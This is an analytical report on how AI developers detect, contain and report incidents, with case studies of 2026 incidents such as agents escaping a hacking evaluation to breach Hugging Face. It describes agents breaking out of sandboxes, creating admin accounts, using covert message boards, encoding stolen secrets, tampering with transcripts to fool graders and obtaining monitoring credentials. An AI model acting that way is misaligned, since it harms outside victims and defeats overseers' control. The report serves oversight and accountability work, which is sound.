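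The breach is more likely to be reportable in the EU. Copying customer records could violate data-protection duties that exist to protect fundamental rights, and the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that its unreleased model was only in a laboratory test, and the regulator could reply that the test moved into real-world conditions once the agent reached somebody else's servers.

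The answer could even differ between models in the same incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had not released one of the two models that took part in the Hugging Face attack, so the exclusion would be easier to claim for that model than for the other.

An assessor doesn't have to use these legal definitions of a reportable incident. The developer's staff have to contain the breach and warn the victim even if the law doesn't require a report, and an assessor who asks only for "reportable incidents" could miss the breach.

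### What the public can see

Both states keep the reports confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, partly because details could threaten public safety or compromise the response. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The public will see only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, which the office must produce from 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin a year later.

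As of December 2026, no reports filed under either state law or the EU's rules appear to be public, nor do any official summaries of the state reports. In August 2026, Cal OES's page on the California law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offered a portal for confidential reports but no published findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports the state has received, if any.

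If the first summary groups incidents together and removes the companies' names, an assessor can't use it to see how any one developer responded. But the exemption covers only the state's copy of an incident report. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from showing its own copy to an auditor or rater in confidence, so an assessor can ask the developer for it.

Normally every three months, large developers also send both states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A breach during testing might appear in a summary even if it isn't reportable as an incident. These summaries are confidential too, and they concern the risk rather than the developer's response.

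#### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public record of a penalty for failing to report an incident under SB 53. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, but the claims CBS News reports are public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so the complaint could still rely partly on SB 53. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

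The lawsuit could reveal more about OpenAI's response than a report to the state would. The parties can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath, whereas SB 53 requires a short, plain statement. But the lawsuit would take time, and a settlement could keep most of the material private.

Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a new unit, announced on 17 November, that will lead enforcement of New York's RAISE Act. The attorney general's office has encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward as whistleblowers. Their reports could be important because regulators have few other ways to learn of an incident that a developer wrongly decided not to report.

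### Sharing and disclosure without a legal duty

The developer in the example may not have to file a report, but it could still choose to warn other developers privately, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. This could help another company stop the same kind of breach within hours. The warning will mostly describe what the agent did, since the developer has no reason to include who woke the executives or how long they took to answer. Outsiders also rarely see such warnings.

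A developer can also publish its own account, which can be far more detailed than a state report and can be updated as the developer learns more. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 and described further changes to its containment and monitoring on 18 August, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). But the developer also chooses which incidents to publish and which details to leave out.

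SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. An account of an incident that gave the wrong discovery date might break these rules, but one that left the date out probably wouldn't, unless the omission made the rest misleading.

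### Incident databases and their counts

If a journalist writes about the breach, it may be recorded in a public database such as the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and group all the reports about it under one incident number, so thirty articles about the same breach should count as one incident.

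The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out articles about harm from AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database counts some near misses as incidents, so the two incident totals aren't directly comparable.

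The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. People used AI far more in 2025 and journalists wrote about it more, so the rise doesn't show that AI became 55% more harmful or that developers became worse at responding.

The database's yearly totals alone can't show whether harm increased, because they also depend on press coverage. If, hypothetically, 1,165 harmful events happened in each year, and the database captured 20% of them in 2024 and 31% in 2025, it would have recorded about 233 and then about 361, with the whole increase coming from better coverage. Harm could also have increased more than the totals did if editors had fallen behind with submissions.

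Merging incidents can also change the count. In a statement quoted by CBS News, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents". Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, reports that the lawsuit alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents, which would make the total at least 81. An editor might enter them all as one incident because they involve the same company's agents and the same lawsuit. Eighty separate entries would equal more than a fifth of the database's total for 2025.

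These counts are even less useful for judging how well a developer responded. Many entries involve deepfakes, scams or faulty chatbots, which may not have been emergencies for any frontier developer. The databases also tend to miss good responses. If staff notice a misbehaving agent within ten minutes and shut it down before it affects anyone, journalists have nothing to report. If staff respond slowly, the agent has time to harm someone, who may then contact the press. A ranking of developers by number of entries would also partly reflect how closely reporters follow each one.

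The databases are still useful for checking a developer's incident list. An assessor can search them for public incidents missing from the list, and an unexplained omission would be a good reason to doubt the rest of it.

### Proposals for stronger reporting

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to tighten SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The breach in the example fits that description almost exactly. But the request, as Engadget quotes it, is for monitoring, so a developer might discover more breaches and still have no duty to report them unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

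A simple change would be to extend that definition to unauthorised access to an outside party's systems, even if no one is killed or injured. Whether that party consented could distinguish incidents from tests, regardless of the developer's intent.

Lawmakers could also require developers to notify the government of all these breaches within 24 hours. California and New York currently apply that deadline only when there is imminent danger to life. Early notice would let officials warn other possible victims while an agent was still active. The Frontier Model Forum has objected to short deadlines in general, arguing that developers need time to work out what happened. A rushed report may be wrong, and the people writing it may also be trying to contain the agent.

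It is probably best to ask developers for very little on the first day. A developer could send a few lines with the name of the affected company, whether the agent was still active and a telephone number, then send a full report weeks later. The EU code already separates first reports from final ones, and US power companies must report a successful attack within an hour of classifying it. A 24-hour notice would still be evidence only of how the developer handled notification, so the later report would have to cover the rest of the response.

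New York may be able to ask for that later report without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the state's regulator consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". The regulator could use this power to ask when the incident began, who noticed it, when staff contained it and what they changed afterwards. This would add a little paperwork for a company that had already written an after-action review.

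Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would reduce the risk that only one state learns of a danger, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

A future federal reporting rule could make California's and New York's records less complete. Both states may let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of every incident report sent to federal authorities, but California's law does not. California could fix this by copying New York's wording.

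### What each channel records about a response

An assessor needs to know when an incident began, when the developer found out, and what its staff did next. The table shows which of these details a report made through each channel would normally contain. It leaves out private sharing between companies, which has no fixed contents.

| Detail | Report to California or New York | Report under the EU code | Developer's own account | Incident databases |
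|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One date for the incident | Part of the timeline | If the developer includes it | The date in press reports, if known |
| Discovery | Not required | Not a separate item in the summary, but the timeline may show it | If the developer includes it | Only if the press covered it |
| Containment | Not required | Corrective actions | Likely, if it went well | Only if the press covered it |
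| Notification | The state knows when it received the report, but not necessarily when the victim heard | The same | If the developer includes it | Usually only the date of publication |
| Decision-maker | Not required | Not required | If the developer includes it | Rarely |
| Plan used | Not required, though large developers must publish a framework for comparison | Not required | If the developer includes it | Rarely |
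| Review | Optional amended report | Root-cause analysis and a final report | If the developer publishes one | A link to it, if someone submits one |

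## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about response

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, published on 26 August 2026, is the most detailed public account of an AI developer handling an emergency. OpenAI describes its mistakes as well as its successes and gives many times to the minute, so an assessor can follow its staff through most of the eight functions. Companies have published much less about the year's other incidents, but the few known dates suggest that developers sometimes took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done.

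### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards. The other was a research model that only a few staff used. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 700 agents in the attack.

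The table lists the main steps of the response, including what OpenAI's staff did about earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Functions called on |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Detect, escalate |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it needn't stop | Detect, classify |
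| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, take it offline and keep its storage | Contain, preserve evidence |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the server's software about the flaw | Notify |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations | Restore |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff cut off their access | Detect and contain (Hugging Face) |
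| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | Notify (Hugging Face) |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and responders start stopping evaluations | Detect, contain |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and realises that its agents were probably the attackers | Classify, notify |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notify |
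| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions | Contain |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | Review |

#### Who noticed the breach first

Hugging Face did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) it reported that it had detected the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI got in touch the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, working from a conference talk by OpenAI staff, dates this contact to 16 July.)

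The alert OpenAI received on 19 July concerned a different intrusion, into its own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an attack on its own systems. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

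OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the breach while warning another company about stolen credentials. Giving that warning was good practice, and a developer that hadn't called would have stayed unaware for longer. But OpenAI's own monitoring had not alerted it to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's security team discovered the intrusion into OpenAI's systems but not the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's first public statement could give a different impression, because in it OpenAI (2026) wrote that the team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The same statement does credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers.

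How long OpenAI took to detect the incident depends on which event counts as its start. It took nine days from 11 July, when an agent first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems; 12 days from 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet; and 55 days from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the internal server. Forlini (2026) says in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know until a week afterwards, which fits a count from the end of the attack. Nine days is the fairest figure for the breach itself, but the longer ones are more useful for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

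#### The warnings that OpenAI misjudged

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The security advisory firm IANS makes a similar judgment in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). But OpenAI's staff did investigate the warning of 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal server, which supplied them with software, as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary.

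The activity was detected but misclassified. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking, so a network scan that would alarm any ordinary security team could look like part of the test. If so, a developer needs a rule for deciding when an agent's conduct is no longer part of a test, and the person on call needs to know that rule.

Escalation also seems to have failed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the next alert on 5 July. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent use a message board in late May. OpenAI doesn't say whether that team told anybody.

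The response on 5 July was much better, at least at first. Agents had overloaded the internal server late the previous day, and while restoring it, staff found an administrator account that shouldn't have existed. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16. They told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July.

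Judged on those two days alone, OpenAI would probably get good marks for containing the problem, keeping the evidence and notifying the vendor. But it restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Staff had repaired the known flaw but hadn't dealt with the agents' habit of looking for a way out and sharing what they found. Restoring service is a success only if the problem stays fixed, so an assessor should examine the days after a restart as well as the repair.

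Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it didn't alert the researchers running the evaluation. That criticism is fair, but better monitoring would not have been enough. On 27 June the alert reached people who understood much of what was happening, and they let the evaluation continue.

#### Who stopped the attack

The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI knew about it, so OpenAI did not contain it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

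Luck may also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, which left fewer agents active on the last day. They don't know why the runs stopped, and the cause may have been unrelated to anyone's response.

OpenAI did contain the later intrusion into its own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluations five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine hosting the internal server and created another administrator account. Agents that work this fast can do a lot of damage before people decide what an alert means.

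The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in California, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. A tabletop exercise on a weekday afternoon can't show how a developer responds at such times. OpenAI had people on call each time, but the first group made the wrong decision and the last took most of the length of a working day to begin containment.

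Responders moved quickly once they had started. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily denied outbound network access to the whole group of research workloads.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the research model. Staff reported on 23 July that all work involving the model's family had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, staff found and shut down one more version that had been receiving little traffic. The delay suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of where its models were running, or at least couldn't act on one quickly. A developer could test this in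 an operational exercise by asking engineers to find every running copy of a harmless model.

#### Evidence and notification

OpenAI did well at preserving evidence. Staff kept the server's storage on 5 July. They also saved the files that agents had left on an outside service before removing them, and locked copies of the research model in restricted storage. In August, OpenAI still had enough records to give outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimated that these datasets were missing a small fraction of the activity.

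OpenAI also notified Hugging Face quickly, on the day it found evidence of a connection, and told the public a day later. The agents had used other people's accounts too. On 28 July, OpenAI reported finding four such accounts on four outside services in connection with the breach, plus a few more from other evaluations. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly but gave no dates, so how quickly it told them is unknown.

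#### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face was the victim, so its response isn't evidence of OpenAI's ability to respond. But it did things that any AI developer might need to do, and it faced two problems that an ordinary security plan could easily omit.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, most of them failed attempts. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. An AI system for sorting alerts eventually flagged the compromise. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours from the first confirmed data leak to the last recorded action.

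Hugging Face's investigators also couldn't use the commercial AI models they had planned to rely on, because the models' safety filters blocked the real attack commands that the investigators needed to analyse. They switched to an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) on Hugging Face's own machines, and finished in hours work that they say would usually take days.

noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded the rest. If Hugging Face had tried to contain the incident by replacing only the credentials found this way, the other three-quarters would have stayed valid. It also replaced others as a precaution, which was sensible because nobody yet knew the full list.

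Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also advises other companies to choose and test a model for investigations before they need one. An AI developer could easily check this in a drill by giving its investigators a realistic attack log and seeing whether their tools will process it.

### What OpenAI changed after the breach

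OpenAI's most important change to its response is that it now expects staff paged about a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alerts come from new monitors that examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

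On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to stop. If a similar rule had covered the alert of 19 July, with the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for a decision, staff would have paused the evaluations by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause or isolate a system, coordinate notices to victims and approve a restart. These are roughly the decisions that went wrong between May and July. OpenAI evidently had a plan before the breach, but the plan left it unclear whether a hacking evaluation was a security problem or a research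 problem.

Many of these changes were unfinished in August. OpenAI wrote that it was still developing the escalation triggers, the tools for stopping evaluations across the company, and a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered a page. An assessor should ask which of them now work and whether anyone has tested them under pressure.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI could design the monitoring knowing what those agents had done. A fairer test would use behaviour that the designers hadn't seen. And a page is useful only if someone acts on it, as the June alert showed.

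#### Pauses in training

Stopping a research evaluation costs a developer fairly little, but pausing the training of its next product can be very expensive. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, which it announced on 18 August, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept a commercial cost after an incident. They are weaker evidence that staff could stop a training run in an emergency, because the leaders had weeks to decide. OpenAI resumed its largest run two days after publishing a report that described several of the new controls as still under development. It may have finished the controls that mattered for that run before restarting. An assessor could ask for the record of who approved the restart and what they checked.

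### Incidents in tests run for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

Other companies disclosed incidents soon after OpenAI did. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, published by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, compares several of them. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv that runs hacking evaluations for AI developers, comes up repeatedly.

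The OpenAI incident that involved Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face breach, though some coverage has blurred the firm's role. An IT Pro headline in ComplexDiscovery's source list calls Irregular the source of the misconfigurations behind the "Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic AI incidents", and a reader could easily assume that this includes the breach. OpenAI's technical report places the breach in an internal evaluation on OpenAI's own research systems and doesn't mention Irregular. ComplexDiscovery says Irregular was not involved in the breach but ran the environment for the other incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that OpenAI later described the Irregular incident as separate.

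| Incident | Who ran the test environment | When the developer learned of it | When the developer spoke publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Irregular | During a review of past tests, date not stated | 30 July |
| OpenAI's separate incident | Irregular | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta's incident | Irregular | Not stated | About a week after Anthropic |

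OpenAI's own staff were responsible for detecting and containing the Hugging Face breach. In the other cases, a developer might depend on its contractor, Irregular, to notice the problem and warn it. An assessor should therefore ask when Irregular first knew, when it told each client, and whether its contracts required it to do so. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contract terms are not public.

#### Anthropic

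Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, from three incidents, in which its Claude models had reached outside systems. The test machines had a live internet connection, although the models had been told they had none. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), from Anadolu Agency, reports that the evaluations dated back to April. If the earliest incident happened that month, the disclosure on 30 July came 91 to 120 days later.

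Detection clearly failed at the time. As far as the published account shows, no alert led anyone to stop the models, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach a third. It deserves credit for searching so many records, since only about one run in 23,500 involved an incident. Anthropic had also kept its old test logs, and would have found nothing if it had deleted them after a month.

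The incidents provide little evidence about containment. According to Anadolu Agency, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. An assessor would want to know who removed it, when, and whether Anthropic traced all 15 systems.

Anthropic also reported that the newest model in its review stopped on its own after identifying that it was on a real system. The model's behaviour is encouraging, but no responder acted, so this should be grouped with model evaluations rather than with evidence of emergency response.

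Anthropic later halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Like OpenAI's pauses, these steps show a willingness to give something up after an incident more than an ability to stop one quickly.

#### Meta

Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. News reports claimed that the model had also altered the company's internal systems. When ComplexDiscovery made its comparison, Meta had not confirmed this claim or published a full incident report.

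An assessor can learn almost nothing about Meta's response from this. The public doesn't know who detected the incident, how long it lasted or whether anyone warned the victim before journalists called. A spokesperson for Irregular, the contractor, said the incident arose from the same fault Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that Irregular was strengthening the security of its evaluations. Meta would still need to show any corrections of its own.

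#### The UK AI Security Institute

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests in which it deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software.

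AISI said that the attempts failed, that it found no harm and that no model had escaped from its test environment, so most of this is close to a near miss. Because AISI ran the tests, the case is mainly evidence of AISI's ability to detect and report such conduct. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI should receive credit for a response that its own staff did not carry out. A developer could still earn credit for what it did after AISI told it, such as checking whether the same model had behaved that way elsewhere.

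### The Medicare portal and the incident of 20 September

OpenAI called Hugging Face quickly, but the Medicare case suggests that it was not reliably good at notification. OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. In October it admitted that its response was "not good enough".

Whether detection or notification failed more badly depends on the exact date of discovery. If OpenAI found the access on 1 August, its detection lag was 44 days and its notification lag was 40. If it found the access on 31 August, the lags were 74 and 10 days. Even 10 days is a long time for a company that had contacted Hugging Face within a day. It is also more than three times New York's 72-hour limit, which didn't yet apply.

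The contrast between the two cases should make an assessor cautious about crediting a developer with a function after one success. OpenAI had a practical reason to call Hugging Face immediately because it needed help cancelling stolen credentials, and the attack was already public. A developer that finds an old intrusion nobody else has noticed has no such pressure, and its lawyers may want to investigate before anyone makes a call. The Medicare case is therefore the better test of whether OpenAI notifies people when it could stay quiet for a while.

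The Medicare case also shows how long a review can take to find related incidents. On 28 July, OpenAI said its review had so far identified no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. It had not yet found the Medicare access, which had happened 40 days earlier. The statement may still have been accurate, because the access may have been less serious than the breach. But a developer's early report that it has found no other incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

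OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

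This response was much broader than the one in June, when staff let an evaluation continue after finding agents using a server to reach other systems. It is some evidence that OpenAI had learned to stop first, although the Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents' probing of government websites earlier in the summer. An assessor would need to know when the first alert came and when the run stopped to tell whether the 30-minute rule had worked.

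### Detection, containment and notification times

The table compares the times that can be worked out from the published dates. It separates the takeover of OpenAI's internal server in June and July from the Hugging Face breach, because staff discovered and handled them separately.

| Incident | Detection lag | Time to containment | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal server, from 26 June | 9 days, although an alert came after 1 | Same day as discovery, but agents regained internet access on 8 July | 1 day to the software's maker |
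| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's response | 9 days | Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, and OpenAI shut down the last related model 9 days after discovery | Same day to Hugging Face, unknown for other services |
| Hugging Face breach, victim's response | Unknown | About 58 hours from the first confirmed leak to the last action | 3 days from the last action to public disclosure |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems, alert on 19 July | Unknown for the full intrusion, which began by 9 July | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert until staff began stopping evaluations | 1 day to Hugging Face about its stolen credentials |
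| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Unknown | 10 to 40 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Unknown, but up to about 4 months | Unknown | Unknown, with one organisation not reached by the time of disclosure |
| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK AISI's runs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's incident of 20 September | Unknown | OpenAI stopped the run, time unknown | Unknown |

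Detection looks like the weakest function. In the cases with usable dates, developers took more than a week to discover what their agents had done, even when an earlier alert had given them a chance to find out sooner. The unknown entries could make the record look better or worse. Companies may have handled some of those incidents within minutes without saying so, but a developer that responded quickly has an obvious reason to publish the times.

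The comparison also favours developers that disclose less. OpenAI has more failures in the table than Meta partly because it published 37 pages about one breach, while Meta confirmed only a few facts. An assessor who ranked the two by visible mistakes would punish OpenAI for its candour. It would make more sense to ask Meta for the missing times and give it no credit until it provides them.

### Emergencies these responses did not test

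All of these incidents involved agents reaching or acting on outside systems without permission, mostly during tests. None required a developer to respond to the theft of its model weights or to stop a customer using a model for a serious attack. OpenAI's staff have now had a lot of practice tracing agents through logs, but that would help less if a thief had a copy of the model.

No developer had to take its main product away from customers in these incidents. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The company lost only research time by shutting that model down, so the episode doesn't show who would decide to withdraw a flagship model or how long they would hesitate.

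The agents were also unusually easy to investigate. They tampered with some of their own transcripts, but mainly to fool the automated system they believed would score their work. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, and the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors used. Wijk and colleagues could still read the agents' reasoning and see why they had joined the attack. Responders might have far more trouble with agents that hid their reasoning, watched the incident channel and moved elsewhere when they saw that responders were about to act. On 19 July the agents already had credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to interfere with the response. A developer could rehearse this harder case by having a red team play the agents with access to the responders' messages.

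## How to verify a developer's account of its response

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI, so an assessor needs to identify which parts someone else could contradict. Checking an account takes seven steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

### Seven steps, from the claims to the corrections

The assessor first splits the account into separate claims and notes, for each one, who acted, when, and what record would show it. "We responded promptly and contained the incident" contains at least two claims, neither with a time. OpenAI writes that it stopped active evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert" of 19 July, but by its own timestamps the first stop came more than five and a half hours after the alert. Both can be true if the investigation took most of that time. Listing the claims shows which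 ones are too vague to check, though not whether any of them is accurate.

The second step is to establish the timeline, preferably from records created for other purposes, such as pages to on-call staff, chat messages and the log of cancelled passwords. It helps if two organisations hold a record of the same event. OpenAI and Willison give different dates for OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face, and the message in Hugging Face's inbox would settle which date is right. The assessor also has to decide where the timeline should start. OpenAI's narrative of the earlier warnings starts on 8 May, but its table of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the internal server.

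Timestamps can be missing or false. The transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside reviewers had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board, because OpenAI copied it after agents had gained administrator access. Even a complete and accurate timeline can't show whether a competent team would have acted sooner.

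The third step is to obtain the response plan from before the incident. OpenAI has been revising its plan since the breach, so the current version is the wrong one for judging what staff did in June. A document system with a version history usually has the old text, or an auditor may have kept a copy. The old plan shows what the company had decided in advance, but not whether the person on call had read it.

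The assessor can compare the plan with the timeline and mark each required action as met, missed or not covered. For example, the advice on 27 June was to let the evaluation continue. If the plan told staff to stop any run that reached other systems, they missed a required action. If the plan didn't cover such runs, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote it. Departing from the plan may also have been sensible, so the assessor should ask the person who made the decision what they knew at the time. The comparison can't show whether the plan itself was good.

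The fifth step is for the assessor to ask the affected party directly, ideally before that party sees the developer's timeline. It can confirm when the warning arrived and whether it was useful, but not when the developer's first alert went off. It may also have reasons to be kind or harsh, such as a contract or a lawsuit. OpenAI quotes the cloud company Modal as confirming that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", but that is still OpenAI's report of what Modal told it. OpenAI calls another affected service only "Organization 1", so an assessor would need confidential access to find out whom to contact.

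The next step is to search for incidents that the developer left out. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more traces of agent activity. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. These incidents look much less serious than the Hugging Face breach, but the researchers found them without access to OpenAI's records.

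An assessor with access can also draw 100 alerts at random from the paging system and check that each one leads to an entry in the incident log or a recorded reason for dismissing it. If all 100 do, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of unexplained alerts is about 3%, by the same calculation as for a run of clean incidents. The outside search is still necessary because this check misses incidents that never set off an alert.

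The last step is to confirm that the developer made the corrections it promised and that they work. This requires a test, because a change record can show only that an engineer installed a fix. In an OpenAI pilot that ended in August, outside researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An assessor should record those corrections as promised and reported, but not yet confirmed. Even a successful retest would cover only the faults already found.

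### A scale of verification

The scale below applies to individual claims. In the Hugging Face case, two companies' records support the date the attack ended, but only OpenAI's account supports the reason for letting the June evaluation continue.

| Level | Example | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | OpenAI's statement that it holds "preparedness exercises" | That the company is willing to make the claim in public | Almost everything about the response |
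| Detailed self-report | OpenAI's 37-page technical report | Whether the account is consistent with itself | Whether the developer chose its facts fairly |
| Confirmation by the affected party | Hugging Face's account of cutting off the agents | When the harm stopped and when a warning arrived | What happened inside the developer |
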